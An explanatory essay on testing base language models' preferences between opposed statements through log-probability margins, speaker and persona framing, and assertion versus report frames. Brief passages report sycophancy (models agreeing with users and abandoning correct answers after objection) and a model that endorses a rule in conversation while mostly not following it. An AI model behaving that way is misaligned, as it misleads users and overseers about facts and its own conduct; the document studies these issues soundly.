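# Speaker and persona framing in tests of what base language models endorse

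## Why a base model's preference between two statements is ambiguous

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a passage, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text only to predict the next token, which produces a base model. Most developers then train it further to follow instructions or act as an assistant, which produces a post-trained model. The chatbots most people have used are post-trained models.

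Researchers sometimes want to know what a base model is inclined to write. Asking it does not work very well, because it may continue the question instead of answering it. In one example from *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), the prompt described a pre-med student with a part-time job and a heavy course load, and asked for a creative solution. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B added another question about how the student should decide what to do, and the base version of Qwen3 8B produced a line about enticing donors.

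Instead of asking the model directly, testers usually write two opposed statements and check which one the model gives a higher probability. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, 2024) reports that probabilities measured a sentence's plausibility more reliably than direct questions did, in both base and instruction-tuned models. Speaker and persona framing is a control for tests that compare probabilities. Testers need a control because the result can be interpreted in at least two ways, and the probabilities alone don't show which is right.

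### From token probabilities to a preference margin

A completion usually spans several tokens, and the model assigns a probability to each one given the prompt and the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole completion. The products become tiny very quickly, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log p(completion | prompt) = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

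This sum is the log probability of the completion. It is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable completion. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum to score answers to multiple-choice questions.

A single log probability means little, since it depends on so many things at once. Testers therefore use a minimal pair, which is two completions that differ only in the feature under test, such as which side of a question they take. The preference margin is the difference between their log probabilities after the same prompt:

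m = log p(preferred) − log p(dispreferred)

"Preferred" is only the tester's label for the side under study, so m comes out negative when the model leans the other way.

Suppose the prompt is "In a shop, the customer is", and the two possible endings are "always right" and something more sceptical. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Completion | Probability of each token in turn | Product | Log probability | Margin of "always right" over it |
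|---|---|---|---|---|
| always right | 0.30, 0.80 | 0.24 | −1.43 | |
| often wrong | 0.04, 0.30 | 0.012 | −4.42 | 3.0 |
| often wrong about this | 0.04, 0.30, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.0012 | −6.73 | 5.3 |
| often mistaken | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.0012 | −6.73 | 5.3 |

The margin m of "always right" over "often wrong" is about 3.0. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), converts that into a two-way probability of 0.95, which is the share "always right" would take if these two completions were the only ones possible. In this example, the two together have a probability of about 0.25, and all other continuations of "the customer is" share the remaining 0.75 or so.

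The same conversion works with more than two options. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) exponentiated and normalised the log probabilities of survey answers, and called the result the model's opinion distribution. They added in a footnote that they do not take models to have opinions of their own, only to reflect those of the people involved in making them. "Preference" needs the same caution, and here it means only that a model gives one statement a higher probability than another.

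### What else moves the margin

The statements in the last two rows of the table express nearly the same opinion as "often wrong", yet both raise the margin from 3.0 to 5.3 and the two-way probability from 0.95 to above 0.99. One uses a less expected word, and the other is longer, so each extra token multiplies its total probability by a number below one. These increases don't reflect how the model leans on the question of customers.

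Qian and colleagues describe two standard corrections, but both have limits. The first divides the log probability by the number of characters. Applied to the table, it leaves gaps of 0.28, 0.19 and 0.36 per character for the three sceptical endings, so the longest ending now looks like the strongest rival to "always right", and the rare word still lowers the score of its side. After this division, the logistic function also no longer gives a true probability of the model. The second correction subtracts the completion's log probability without the question, which removes the advantage of endings that are likely anywhere. This only partly corrects for a fixed saying, because "always right" owes much of its familiarity to the words "the customer is" before it. The corrected score measures how much the prompt raises the completion's log probability, and a well-worn phrase will score highly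 on that.

A better remedy is to match the two sides. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) regenerated a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs using common, rare and very rare words, keeping word rarity similar within each pair. Across seven base models, the log probability per word of the grammatical sentences fell by an average of 2.58 from the common set to the very rare set. The margin within pairs barely moved, changing by between −0.24 and +0.10, and accuracy fell by between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points.

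Opposed opinions are harder to match than grammatical errors, partly because one side often has a single standard wording and the other has dozens. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that different wordings of one idea compete for a finite amount of probability, so the most likely string may not express the best answer. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, works out how this affects a two-way comparison. Suppose half the training text gives one answer in a fixed form and the other half gives the opposite answer in N equally common forms. A model that only reproduces those frequencies assigns 0.5 to the first form and 0.5/N to each of the others, so the first answer wins every two-way comparison even though the two answers have equal total probability. With ten equally common sceptical wordings, the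 slogan about customers would get a margin of log 10, or about 2.3, from an evenly split corpus.

The effect is large. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. At 86 million parameters, the models favoured the correct solution over one sampled error in 87.4% of pairs. When Krestnikov included every error the generator could have produced, the correct solution had 59.0% of the total probability. Matching the training frequencies alone would have given it 50%.

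Even when two opposed statements match perfectly in length, vocabulary and number of wordings, the margin between them always depends partly on how often people write each message down. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats the probability of a string as the product of two hidden things, the message someone wants to convey and whether they convey it grammatically. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", although both are good English, because people write about some man more often than about a Cordelia. Minimal pairs work for grammar because both sentences carry (nearly) the same message, so its probability cancels out of the margin. Two opposed statements must carry different messages, so the probabilities of those messages don't cancel in the same way.

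### Prevalence and endorsement

A positive margin can be read as a sign of prevalence or of endorsement. Prevalence is how often a statement or its wording occurs in the training text, whoever says it and for whatever purpose. Endorsement is commitment to the statement by the writer or character whose text the model is continuing. It does not require the model to believe anything or the statement to be true.

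Usually the two go together, since people tend to repeat what they think. YouGov (2026) asked 2,247 US adult citizens about 30 common proverbs, and 92% agreed that actions speak louder than words. A high margin for that saying would fit either reading and so would teach a tester nothing. "The customer is always right" is more useful: 31% agreed with it and 47% disagreed. "If you can't beat them, join them" did worse still, at 23% against 49%. These are sayings that nearly everyone can complete and that rather few will defend. (The respondents are not the authors of any model's training text, so the poll shows only that a phrase can be common while support for it is thin. It does not supply the right margin.)

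People can repeat a proverb without endorsing it. Davis, Danforth and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Paremiology*, describe proverbs as carrying the wisdom of a culture and not of the speaker, which lets people use them impersonally. "The customer is always right" began as an exhortation to shop staff, and it can appear in a training manual, a cashier's complaint or the title of an article arguing that it is nonsense. All of these uses raise the probability of "always right" after "the customer is", but only some come from a writer who agrees with the slogan. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes the same confusion in automatic classifiers, which flag posts that repeat a hateful or false sentence in order to rebut it.

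Familiarity alone sometimes seems to determine which wording a model favors. In a task called Memo Trap, from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies its first word, "Absence". Most families of models did worse at this as they grew larger, because the larger ones more often recited the famous phrase. They did so against an explicit instruction, in a task that doesn't involve anyone's view of absence.

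Other results are harder to classify. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on questions that some people answer wrongly, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. The paper calls false answers like the second "imitative falsehoods", meaning false statements with a high likelihood on the training distribution, and tries to distinguish them from errors caused by a question's odd phrasing. But because the definition is based on likelihood, it covers both sentences that their writers believed and sentences that they copied into a list of superstitions, and the bad luck answer could be either.

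### Why the difference matters before post-training

This ambiguity was long mostly a measurement problem, but it has become more pressing because researchers now alter training text to give a model particular dispositions before training it as an assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to include a desired persona and its values in that text from the start. Researchers hope that values learned this early will last better than values added at the end of training.

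Training a model on thousands of documents about a theme also makes the sentences in them more familiar to it. If the documents are about an AI system that accepts being switched off, the margin for "I would accept being switched off" over its opposite will probably rise, and it might well rise even if every document quoted the sentence in order to mock it. Researchers want to know whether the speakers the model imitates, above all the AI assistant, now endorse the sentence, because post-training will draw on one of those speakers. If only the wording has become familiar, post-training may have little to draw on.

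Some recent evidence suggests that this concern is realistic. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied alignment midtraining, which continues the training of a base model on ordinary-looking documents about the rules or motives it should have. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships, then fine-tuned it on example decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. In conversation, though, the two versions discussed and endorsed the charter at roughly equal rates. The result does not transfer directly to base models' preferences between statements, because these models were fine-tuned and the test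 did not measure a preference margin. It does show that a model can discuss and endorse a rule about as often as a model that usually follows it, while mostly failing to follow it itself.

Comparing margins before and after the added text can also mislead, because a change between two checkpoints can be a passing swing that the new documents did not cause. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved checkpoints of the base model OLMo3 and found that it switched back and forth between favouring what sounds true and what is true, for example on whether a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. On a related arithmetic test, the 32-billion-parameter version went from 81% accuracy to 0% and back to 82% within about 40 billion tokens of training.

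Speaker and persona framing is another way to address the ambiguity. The tester changes who is speaking, or how committed the speaker is to the statement. For example, a shop manager gives the slogan as personal advice in one version, and "people often say" introduces it in another. The wording of the two completions stays the same, and so does their frequency in the training text. The tester measures how far the margin between the completions shifts from one version to the next, and normally compares this with the shift on unrelated pairs (a difference in differences).

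## What it could mean for a base model to endorse a statement

Researchers testing for endorsement first have to decide whose commitment to the statement they are looking for. A base model learns from text by millions of people who disagree with one another, and a short prompt usually doesn't show which of them is writing.

### A model of many authors

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives an influential account of this. People write because they have beliefs and desires and intend to communicate something to a reader. The training text preserves only their sentences, but a model can predict those sentences better if it infers something about the writer. For example, if a text starts to set out the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a plausible continuation has to fit the other beliefs of someone who thinks they are, even though hardly anyone does.

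Andreas tried the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia with equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions, each by a single author, and trained a small network on them without authorship labels. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and 36% fitted only an O-type author. A simple classifier identified the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

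This network can write like an A-type author, but it has no position of its own, since one article may contradict the next. Andreas generalizes this in a footnote, arguing that if a corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition. Only the individual agents it models in a given context have beliefs. Real models represent such agents much less coherently. In one GPT-3 sample that Andreas quotes, the narrator contradicts themselves, saying both that they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died and that they ate it throughout childhood because she always made it.

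Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, add that a model need not settle on one author even while it is writing. They compare it to a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot has supposedly thought of an object. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and regenerates the reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it never picked one. In the same way, they suggest, a model maintains a distribution of characters consistent with the text so far, which they call simulacra in superposition. They argue that the simulator producing these characters has no beliefs or goals, and that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of the base model.

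Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extended this picture to chatbots. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training mostly refines one of them, the Assistant. They consider several views on whether all of a chatbot's goal-directed behaviour comes from that character. On the "shoggoth" view, at one extreme, the model has its own goals and merely plays the Assistant. On the "operating system" view, at the other, the model is a neutral engine and only the characters have goals. Between these, post-training might produce a simple router that switches between personas and so serves a goal that none of them has. They also consider an intermediate persona who plays the Assistant, and a story whose plot leads the Assistant to outcomes it did not intend. They are unsure which view is right, though they note that people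 usually see base models as predictors without agency.

### The same preference from different authors

The many-authors account has a simple mathematical form. Let c be the prompt, y a completion and a an author who might have written the text:

p(y | c) = Σₐ p(a | c) · p(y | a, c)

The first factor is how likely each author is, given the prompt. The second is how likely that author is to continue with y. The model's probability of y is the average of the second factor, weighted by the first. Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, write this average as an integral over personas and use it to choose examples for a prompt. They choose statements that are much more likely from the target persona than from the model in general, because these should raise that persona's weight. Given three examples chosen this way, the base model GPT-J gave yes-or-no answers that matched the persona 67.0% of the time,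 compared with 58.4% for three random examples from the same pool.

The formula describes a model's behaviour and does not require the model to contain a list of authors. *R$^2$A* (2026) uses a similar decomposition and makes this explicit. A tester also cannot look up the weights, because a pretrained model has no known prior over personas to check against, as *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) points out.

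Suppose a model gives "always right" a two-way probability of 60% after "The customer is". This could happen because every author in the mix would write "always right" 60% of the time, or because 60% of the authors always write it and the other 40% never do. The table shows what follows if the shop manager belongs to the 60% and the cashier to the 40%.

| | Prompt names nobody | Prompt names the manager | Prompt names the cashier |
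|---|---|---|---|
| Every author writes it 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 60% of authors always write it, 40% never do | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With nobody named, both populations give the same probability and so the same preference margin, log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. More precise measurement would not help, because the two are identical at that point. Naming the speaker puts nearly all the weight on one author and separates them. In the first population the margin stays at 0.41. In the second it becomes very large and changes sign between the manager and the cashier. (If "always" means 99% of the time and "never" means 1%, the two margins are about +4.6 and −4.6.)

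A second statement from the same text can have a similar effect. If an author has already defended the slogan, the chance that they will side with it again is still 60% in the first population but 100% in the second, where the earlier statement in effect identifies the author. A long prompt can therefore reveal quite a lot about who is speaking even if it names nobody.

A real example comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. Andreas reports that Lin and colleagues got roughly 38% truthful answers with a generic prompt. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Both of these prompts also contained sample answers to unrelated questions, so the professor's name may not account for the whole increase. Still, the 38% figure clearly did not apply to every speaker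 the model could imitate.

A case where naming the speaker changes nothing is harder to interpret. The possible authors may all agree, or the name may be uninformative and leave the model's weighting of those authors roughly unchanged, as one would expect if the prompt attributes the slogan to somebody called Alice. Even a distinctive name helps only if the training text gives some indication of what that speaker would say about the matter.

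*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) studied this with invented arithmetic. Each equation began with an agent's name, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. In one version of the data, some agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, while others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, agents were truthful about different operators, with no overall pattern. The paper then tested small models on new agents, which the models had seen use only some of the operators. In the first version, the probability of a true answer rose with the agent's truthfulness, but in the second the results varied widely. A frame that names a speaker probably depends on a similar regularity. A model may never have read a cashier's opinion of a particular slogan, but it can still extrapolate from other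 opinions if cashiers tend to think alike.

A prompt with no explicit frame still implies a speaker, whom the tester did not choose and may not be able to identify. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, it continued with the metadata of a Python notebook, as if the request were a line inside a file. Claude Opus 4.6 is a post-trained model, but they report that such models write much like base models when the text is not a dialogue. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) also notes that a pretrained model's distribution over characters is not uniform.

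### Three senses of endorsement

When someone reports that a base model endorses a statement, they could mean at least three different things.

Default-speaker endorsement means that the model favours the statement as the writer's own assertion when the prompt names nobody. This is the closest a single prompt can get to measuring a model's position, but it is an average that may not describe any individual author. In the second population above, the default speaker favours the slogan 60 to 40, although every author is certain one way or the other.

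Named-speaker endorsement means the model favours the statement when the frame specifies who is asserting it, such as a shop manager giving advice. Surveys that ask base models to answer as members of some group test for this. The result shows what the model has learned about managers, or at least about how people portray them in writing, and the same model might disfavour the statement when the speaker is a cashier.

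A cross-speaker preference is one that holds whoever is speaking, including speakers who have no obvious reason to share it. It sounds the most like a property of the model itself, but it is also the easiest to get by accident, because a stock phrase may be the most likely ending for any speaker. If "always right" is more likely than "often wrong" for the manager, the cashier and a visiting astronomer, that could be a view they share or just a familiar string of words. Changing the speaker's name will not distinguish between these explanations.

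Some evidence suggests that models have tendencies of their own that persist across roles. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters in 40 stories and compared what each character did at 3,846 decision points with what the model produced without the persona. In three out of four choices, the model's default was something the persona would accept. Where they differed, the model was more cautious than the character. Such a tendency could shift the margin in the same direction for every speaker in a test.

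Marks and colleagues looked for such a pull in a base model in one experiment and did not find it. In their prompts, a user offers two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it dislikes, and says that a coin toss will decide. The model then completes the user's sentence with the result. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the side for the task it preferred 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it systematically favoured the tasks it liked, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%. However, this experiment covers only one base model and tasks that its post-trained version strongly liked or disliked, so the base model could still have other preferences that hold across speakers.

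### A villain, an encyclopedia and an unsigned post

Suppose the villain of a novel declares that the weak exist to serve the strong. A good model should give the line a high probability in that character's dialogue, which is named-speaker endorsement. It is a cross-speaker preference only if the model would also have other speakers say it, including kind ones. The default speaker is less clear, because the passage has both a character and a novelist, and the novelist wrote the line without agreeing with it. Marks and colleagues note that continuing even a short story requires modeling both the characters' beliefs and the story's implicit author. A tester who wants the novelist's opinion would do better with a frame in which the novelist speaks directly, such as an interview.

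Researchers who care about what post-training might draw on can't discard a statement just because it comes from a fictional villain and no real author agrees with it. Marks and colleagues describe work on GPT-4o that found an internal "toxic persona" feature, which was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. The same feature most strongly controlled the bad behaviour that appeared after narrow fine-tuning.

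An encyclopedia raises a different problem because its default speaker is fairly well defined, as an impersonal writer who states facts directly and attributes opinions to other people. If a model assigns a higher probability to "always right" in an article about the slogan, the article is probably quoting the slogan without endorsing it. Naming the encyclopedia does not help much, since this identifies a type of document and not a person with views. The author's preferences can still affect an article written in this impersonal style. In *LLMpedia* (2026), models wrote encyclopedia articles under different political personas. The left-leaning persona gave more prominence to progressive-leaning figures, and the conservative one to established institutional figures. Comparing the probabilities of two opposed sentences would miss this difference, because it lies in which people the article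 mentions.

Of the three kinds of endorsement, a single prompt framed as an unsigned forum post can show only default-speaker endorsement, and the tester learns little from it. The author could be anyone who tends to post in such places, so the tester still can't distinguish between the two populations that both give 60%. Adding a detail, such as a remark that the writer has worked on a till for ten years, would narrow the range of possible authors. If the margin changes sign when such details change, the original figure was an average over people who disagree. If the margin keeps its sign across a wide range of details, it may reflect a cross-speaker preference, but the tester then has to rule out familiar wording as the cause.

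### Whether a text predictor can endorse anything

A sceptic could object that none of this is endorsement, because endorsing a statement means intending to stand behind it, and a program that predicts text doesn't intend anything. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* goes further, arguing that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions for their outputs to mean anything. It also rejects the suggestion that deference to human speakers could replace those intentions, but it allows that people can acquire true beliefs from the outputs.

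A tester can accept the whole argument and still run the tests, because they need only a behavioural definition of endorsement. In this thinner sense, a speaker endorses a statement if the model favours it over its opposite when that speaker is asserting something in their own voice, and if the preference does not come merely from the wording. Whether this holds depends on the probabilities the model assigns after certain prompts, not on whether the model has a mind.

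Several writers have drawn a similar distinction. Marks and colleagues think it may be fraught to attribute beliefs to a language model but sensible to attribute them to the characters in its stories. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, argues that a simple chatbot cannot check its words against the world, an ability central to belief in the fullest sense, but that it is still useful to think of it as playing someone who has beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-belief". According to *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he defines it as interpretivists define belief (roughly, a system believes whatever its behaviour is best interpreted as showing), but only as a stipulation. Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to an entity bound to a particular conversation, not to the abstract model, which fits a definition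 of endorsement that depends on who is speaking.

The thin definition of "endorse" seems sound, but it implies less than the word ordinarily does. A model may give a high probability to a bishop affirming the resurrection because it has learned what bishops say. That doesn't show what the model would do as an agent, or whether post-training would draw on the bishop persona. The sceptic's objection is strongest against preferences that hold across speakers, where it is tempting to say that the model itself is committed.

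### The dispute over agreement with users

A disagreement from 2022 and 2023 shows how easily the three senses get mixed up. Perez and colleagues had written questions, framed as a dialogue between a "Human" and an "Assistant", in which a user describes their background and opinions and then asks which of two answers is better. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and that later training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. The blogger nostalgebraist then reran the language-research questions on OpenAI's base models and found little or no such agreement. Wei and colleagues found the tendency in the larger base versions of Google's PaLM.

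The tests behind these results measured named-speaker endorsement of users' statements for only one speaker, "Assistant". To a base model, the Assistant is a character in a transcript, who may be agreeable or argumentative depending on what similar transcripts in the training text were like. If the character agrees with a conservative user in one prompt and a liberal user in the next, the model has not shown a cross-speaker preference for either view.

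Newer measurements suggest that base models do lean towards the user, but less than the chatbots made from them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran the opinion questions on three families of open models. The base versions sided with the user in 71% to 72% of the answers that took a clear side, and the final chatbot versions in 92% to 94%.

Yao and colleagues argue that the wider literature had confused being influenced by a claim in the prompt with giving up an answer after the user objects ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"). They tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages on factual multiple-choice questions. A claim in the prompt influenced every base model, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable stranger's. Giving up an answer after an objection came mostly from post-training. The three base models that they could test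 this way gave up at most 20% of their correct answers at nearly every level of certainty, while the released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held with low certainty.

This doesn't explain why Perez and colleagues disagreed with nostalgebraist, since both measured agreement with an opinion already in the prompt. But they tested different models, and those models may have learned from different kinds of dialogue.

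## Assertion, report, quotation and narration as frames

Under the behavioural definition, a speaker endorses a statement only when they assert it in their own voice. A tester therefore has to know which wordings assert a statement and which only pass it on. The frame is the wording around a statement that shows who is speaking and whether they assert it, and the item is the statement itself. Philosophers and linguists have worked out most of the relevant distinctions for human speech, and testers can use them.

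### What a speaker takes on by asserting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case. A speaker can use the words for a claim without making it. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" claims that rain would bring out umbrella salesmen, but not that it is raining. In Gottlob Frege's term, the words "it is raining" lack assertoric force in that sentence. The words "the customer is always right" also lack it in "People often say that the customer is always right".

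On several accounts, asserting something also creates a commitment. Charles Sanders Peirce held that people who assert something become liable to penalties if it turns out to be false. On Robert Brandom's account, the speaker has to defend the claim against legitimate challenges, and hearers may claim whatever follows from it. On John MacFarlane's, the speaker can avoid defending the claim only by withdrawing it or by passing that job to someone whose testimony they relied on.

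A speaker can take on this commitment without believing the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Stella, a teacher who firmly believes in creationism but tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, because she recognises that the evidence for evolution is stronger. If a pupil objected, Stella would have to defend the statement. If endorsement means commitment, it therefore depends on what Stella tells the class. A model trained on a transcript of the lesson could also learn only from what she tells them.

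A speaker can also become committed to a proposition without asserting it. Someone who says "My neighbour knows that the customer is always right" is making a claim about the neighbour, but can hardly go on to deny the slogan. This fits Marsili's view in *The definition of assertion* (2024) that a commitment amounts to an assertion only if the speaker acquires it by explicitly presenting the proposition as true.

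### Why "knows that" implies the claim and "says that" does not

Anyone who asserts "Jane knows that it is snowing" is committed to the claim that it is snowing, because the sentence is false otherwise. Asserting "Jane says that it is snowing" commits them only to the claim that Jane says so. Linguists use the term speaker commitment for what the person uttering the whole sentence is committed to. A closely related term is veridicality. In *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, Ross and Pavlick (2019) call a context veridical when people take the propositions in it to be true, even if nobody explicitly asserts them.

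A speaker who uses "know" is usually still committed to the truth of the clause that follows it when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. "Jane doesn't know that it is snowing" still suggests that it is snowing. Jiang and de Marneffe (2019), in *Do You Know That Florence Is Packed with Visitors?*, point out that someone who asks the question in their title seems to believe that Florence is packed, unlike someone who asks "Do you think that Florence is packed with visitors?"

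Ross and Pavlick record what a verb implies about its complement (the clause after it) in a plain sentence and in a negated one. "Know that" implies that the complement is true in both. "Manage to" implies that it is true in the plain sentence and false in the negated one, so "she didn't manage to pass" implies that she failed. "Say that", "claim that", "think that" and "believe that" don't imply that the complement is true or that it is false.

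Readers don't always follow these rules. Ross and Pavlick collected three ratings for each of 1,498 sentences and their negations, covering 137 verb constructions, on a scale from −2 (the complement is definitely not true) to 2 (definitely true). The averages for each verb mostly followed the theory, but people tended to draw conclusions even from neutral verbs. For example, they rated the claim that the GAO, a US government auditor, was unwilling to compromise at 1.7 after reading that the GAO had indicated this, and at −1.0 after reading that it had not. Reporting a claim seems to make it more credible, so a tester shouldn't assume that a reported claim has no effect on readers or on a model trained on their writing.

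Even the verb "know" is an imperfect guide to whether the speaker believes its complement. *The CommitmentBank* (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019) contains 1,200 passages of news, fiction and dialogue in which a verb such as "know" or "think" appears in a question or a conditional, or under negation or a modal such as "might". At least eight people rated each passage for how certain the speaker was of the complement, from −3 (certain that it is false) to +3 (certain that it is true). "Did you know that wasps lay their eggs in ladybirds" scored +3, while "How do you know the baby was born here?" scored −0.25. Verbs like "know" received higher ratings overall, but the ratings did not clearly separate them from the other verbs.

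The verb's subject ("I", "you" or someone else) predicted the ratings about as well as the type of verb did (0.124 against 0.126, on a measure where 1 is a perfect fit). One dog owner said that they didn't know that they would trade their dog, and clearly meant that they wouldn't. Changing "my neighbour" to "I" in a test may therefore alter the commitment as much as changing the verb would. In *Did It Happen?*, de Marneffe, Manning and Potts show that context and world knowledge also strongly affect whether readers take an event to have happened.

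### One item in six frames

Six frames cover most of what testers need.

- A plain assertion states the item as the text's own claim and names no speaker.
- An unattributed report states that unnamed people say or believe it.
- An attributed belief states that a particular person believes it.
- A direct quotation reproduces a particular person's words.
- A first-person narrator is an "I" who tells a story or gives an account, and states the item along the way.
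- A third-person narrator does the same from outside the events, without being one of the characters.

The table shows the slogan about customers in each frame, with the scored words in bold. For the other half of the minimal pair, the tester replaces only those words with "often wrong".

| Frame | Text, with scored words in bold | Who is committed to the slogan | What a reader may infer about it |
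|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | There is a bakery on this street. In a shop, the customer is **always right** | The unnamed writer | It is true, if the writer is reliable |
| Unattributed report | On this street, people commonly say that in a shop, the customer is **always right** | Nobody in particular | It is a common saying, and may or may not be true |
| Attributed belief | My neighbour on this street believes that in a shop, the customer is **always right** | The neighbour, but not the writer | The neighbour accepts it, perhaps wrongly |
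| Direct quotation | My neighbour on this street regularly says, "In a shop, the customer is **always right** | The neighbour, if sincere | The neighbour uses these words |
| First-person narrator | I own the bakery on this street. In a shop, the customer is **always right** | The baker | It is true, if the baker is reliable |
| Third-person narrator | Maria owns the bakery on this street. In a shop, the customer is **always right** | The narrator, or Maria if this is her thought | It holds in the story, if the narrator is reliable |

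Plain assertion and the two narrators are assertive frames, because the voice telling the text states the item. The report and the attributed belief are descriptive frames, because their writer claims only that people say the slogan or that the neighbour believes it. Quotation falls in between, since the neighbour asserts the slogan while the writer only reports that they did. The closing quotation mark comes after the scored words.

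The neighbour's commitment is weaker in the belief frame than the table suggests, because people can believe something without ever having said it, and would then have nothing to withdraw. "I think that the customer is always right" resembles the belief frame but belongs with the assertive frames as a hedged assertion, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "I think that" among the phrases that soften an assertion.

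Quoted speakers and narrators are not always sincere. An actor who says "I'm in the biology department" on stage isn't inviting the audience to believe this about the actor. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a classroom example in which Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This is absurd if Robin is asserting both halves, but it makes sense if Robin is reading the first half from a worksheet and adding a comment. A novelist who writes a baker's lines need not believe them, whereas in a memoir the baker and the author would be the same person.

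With a third-person narrator, it can be unclear whose view the sentence gives. Novelists often include a character's thoughts in the narration without quotation marks or "she thought", so the line about customers could easily be Maria's. If the tester wants the narrator's own view, it helps to choose a narrator who comments openly on the characters.

### Scoring the claim or scoring a verdict

In the table, the scored words are part of the claim. This design measures what the model expects such a speaker to say, or what it expects others to report them as saying or believing. The other design leaves the whole claim in the prompt and scores a verdict that comes after it:

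On this street, people commonly say that in a shop, the customer is always right. That view of customers is **correct** / **mistaken**

Scoring the verdict measures whether the text goes on to accept the claim, which can easily differ from how probable the claim's wording is. After "people commonly say that", a famous slogan should be likely even if no writer agrees with it, because a common saying is the expected continuation. A writer who reports the slogan might then call it mistaken. A high margin for the slogan in the report frame is therefore weak evidence of endorsement, though the tester can compare it with the margin under assertion.

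People rarely write that a neighbour believes water is wet. They tend to mention beliefs that are odd, disputed or relevant to the story. When a claim is scored inside an attributed belief, the margin therefore probably reflects which beliefs people find worth mentioning as well as which ones neighbours hold.

The verdict design scores the same words for both sides of the question, so the slogan's familiar wording cannot directly favour one of them. However, the training text may also contain stock verdicts, since writers who bring up a common saying often do so to correct it. After a report, the verdict "That is true" would be ambiguous, because it could mean that people do say this. Referring to "that view of customers" instead avoids the problem.

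Some frames also make a model more likely to accept whatever comes before the verdict. The tester can check for this by running the verdict after both claims. Let a be the margin of "correct" over "mistaken" after "always right", and b the same margin after "often wrong":

general acceptance = (a + b) / 2

leaning towards the slogan = (a − b) / 2

If a is 0.4 and b is 1.2 (invented figures), the general acceptance is 0.8 and the leaning is −0.4. Both claims tend to be accepted, but the sceptical one more readily. A tester who ran only the slogan would have seen a positive margin and wrongly concluded that the text leaned towards the slogan. The split is exact only if the frame raises acceptance of both claims equally.

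In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) use a yes-or-no version of this check. They give a model a false claim in one of 19 forms, such as "I've heard that London is the capital of France", and then ask separately whether the capital is Paris and whether it is London. They count the model as accepting the claim only if it answers no to Paris and yes to London, so a model that answers yes to everything is not counted.

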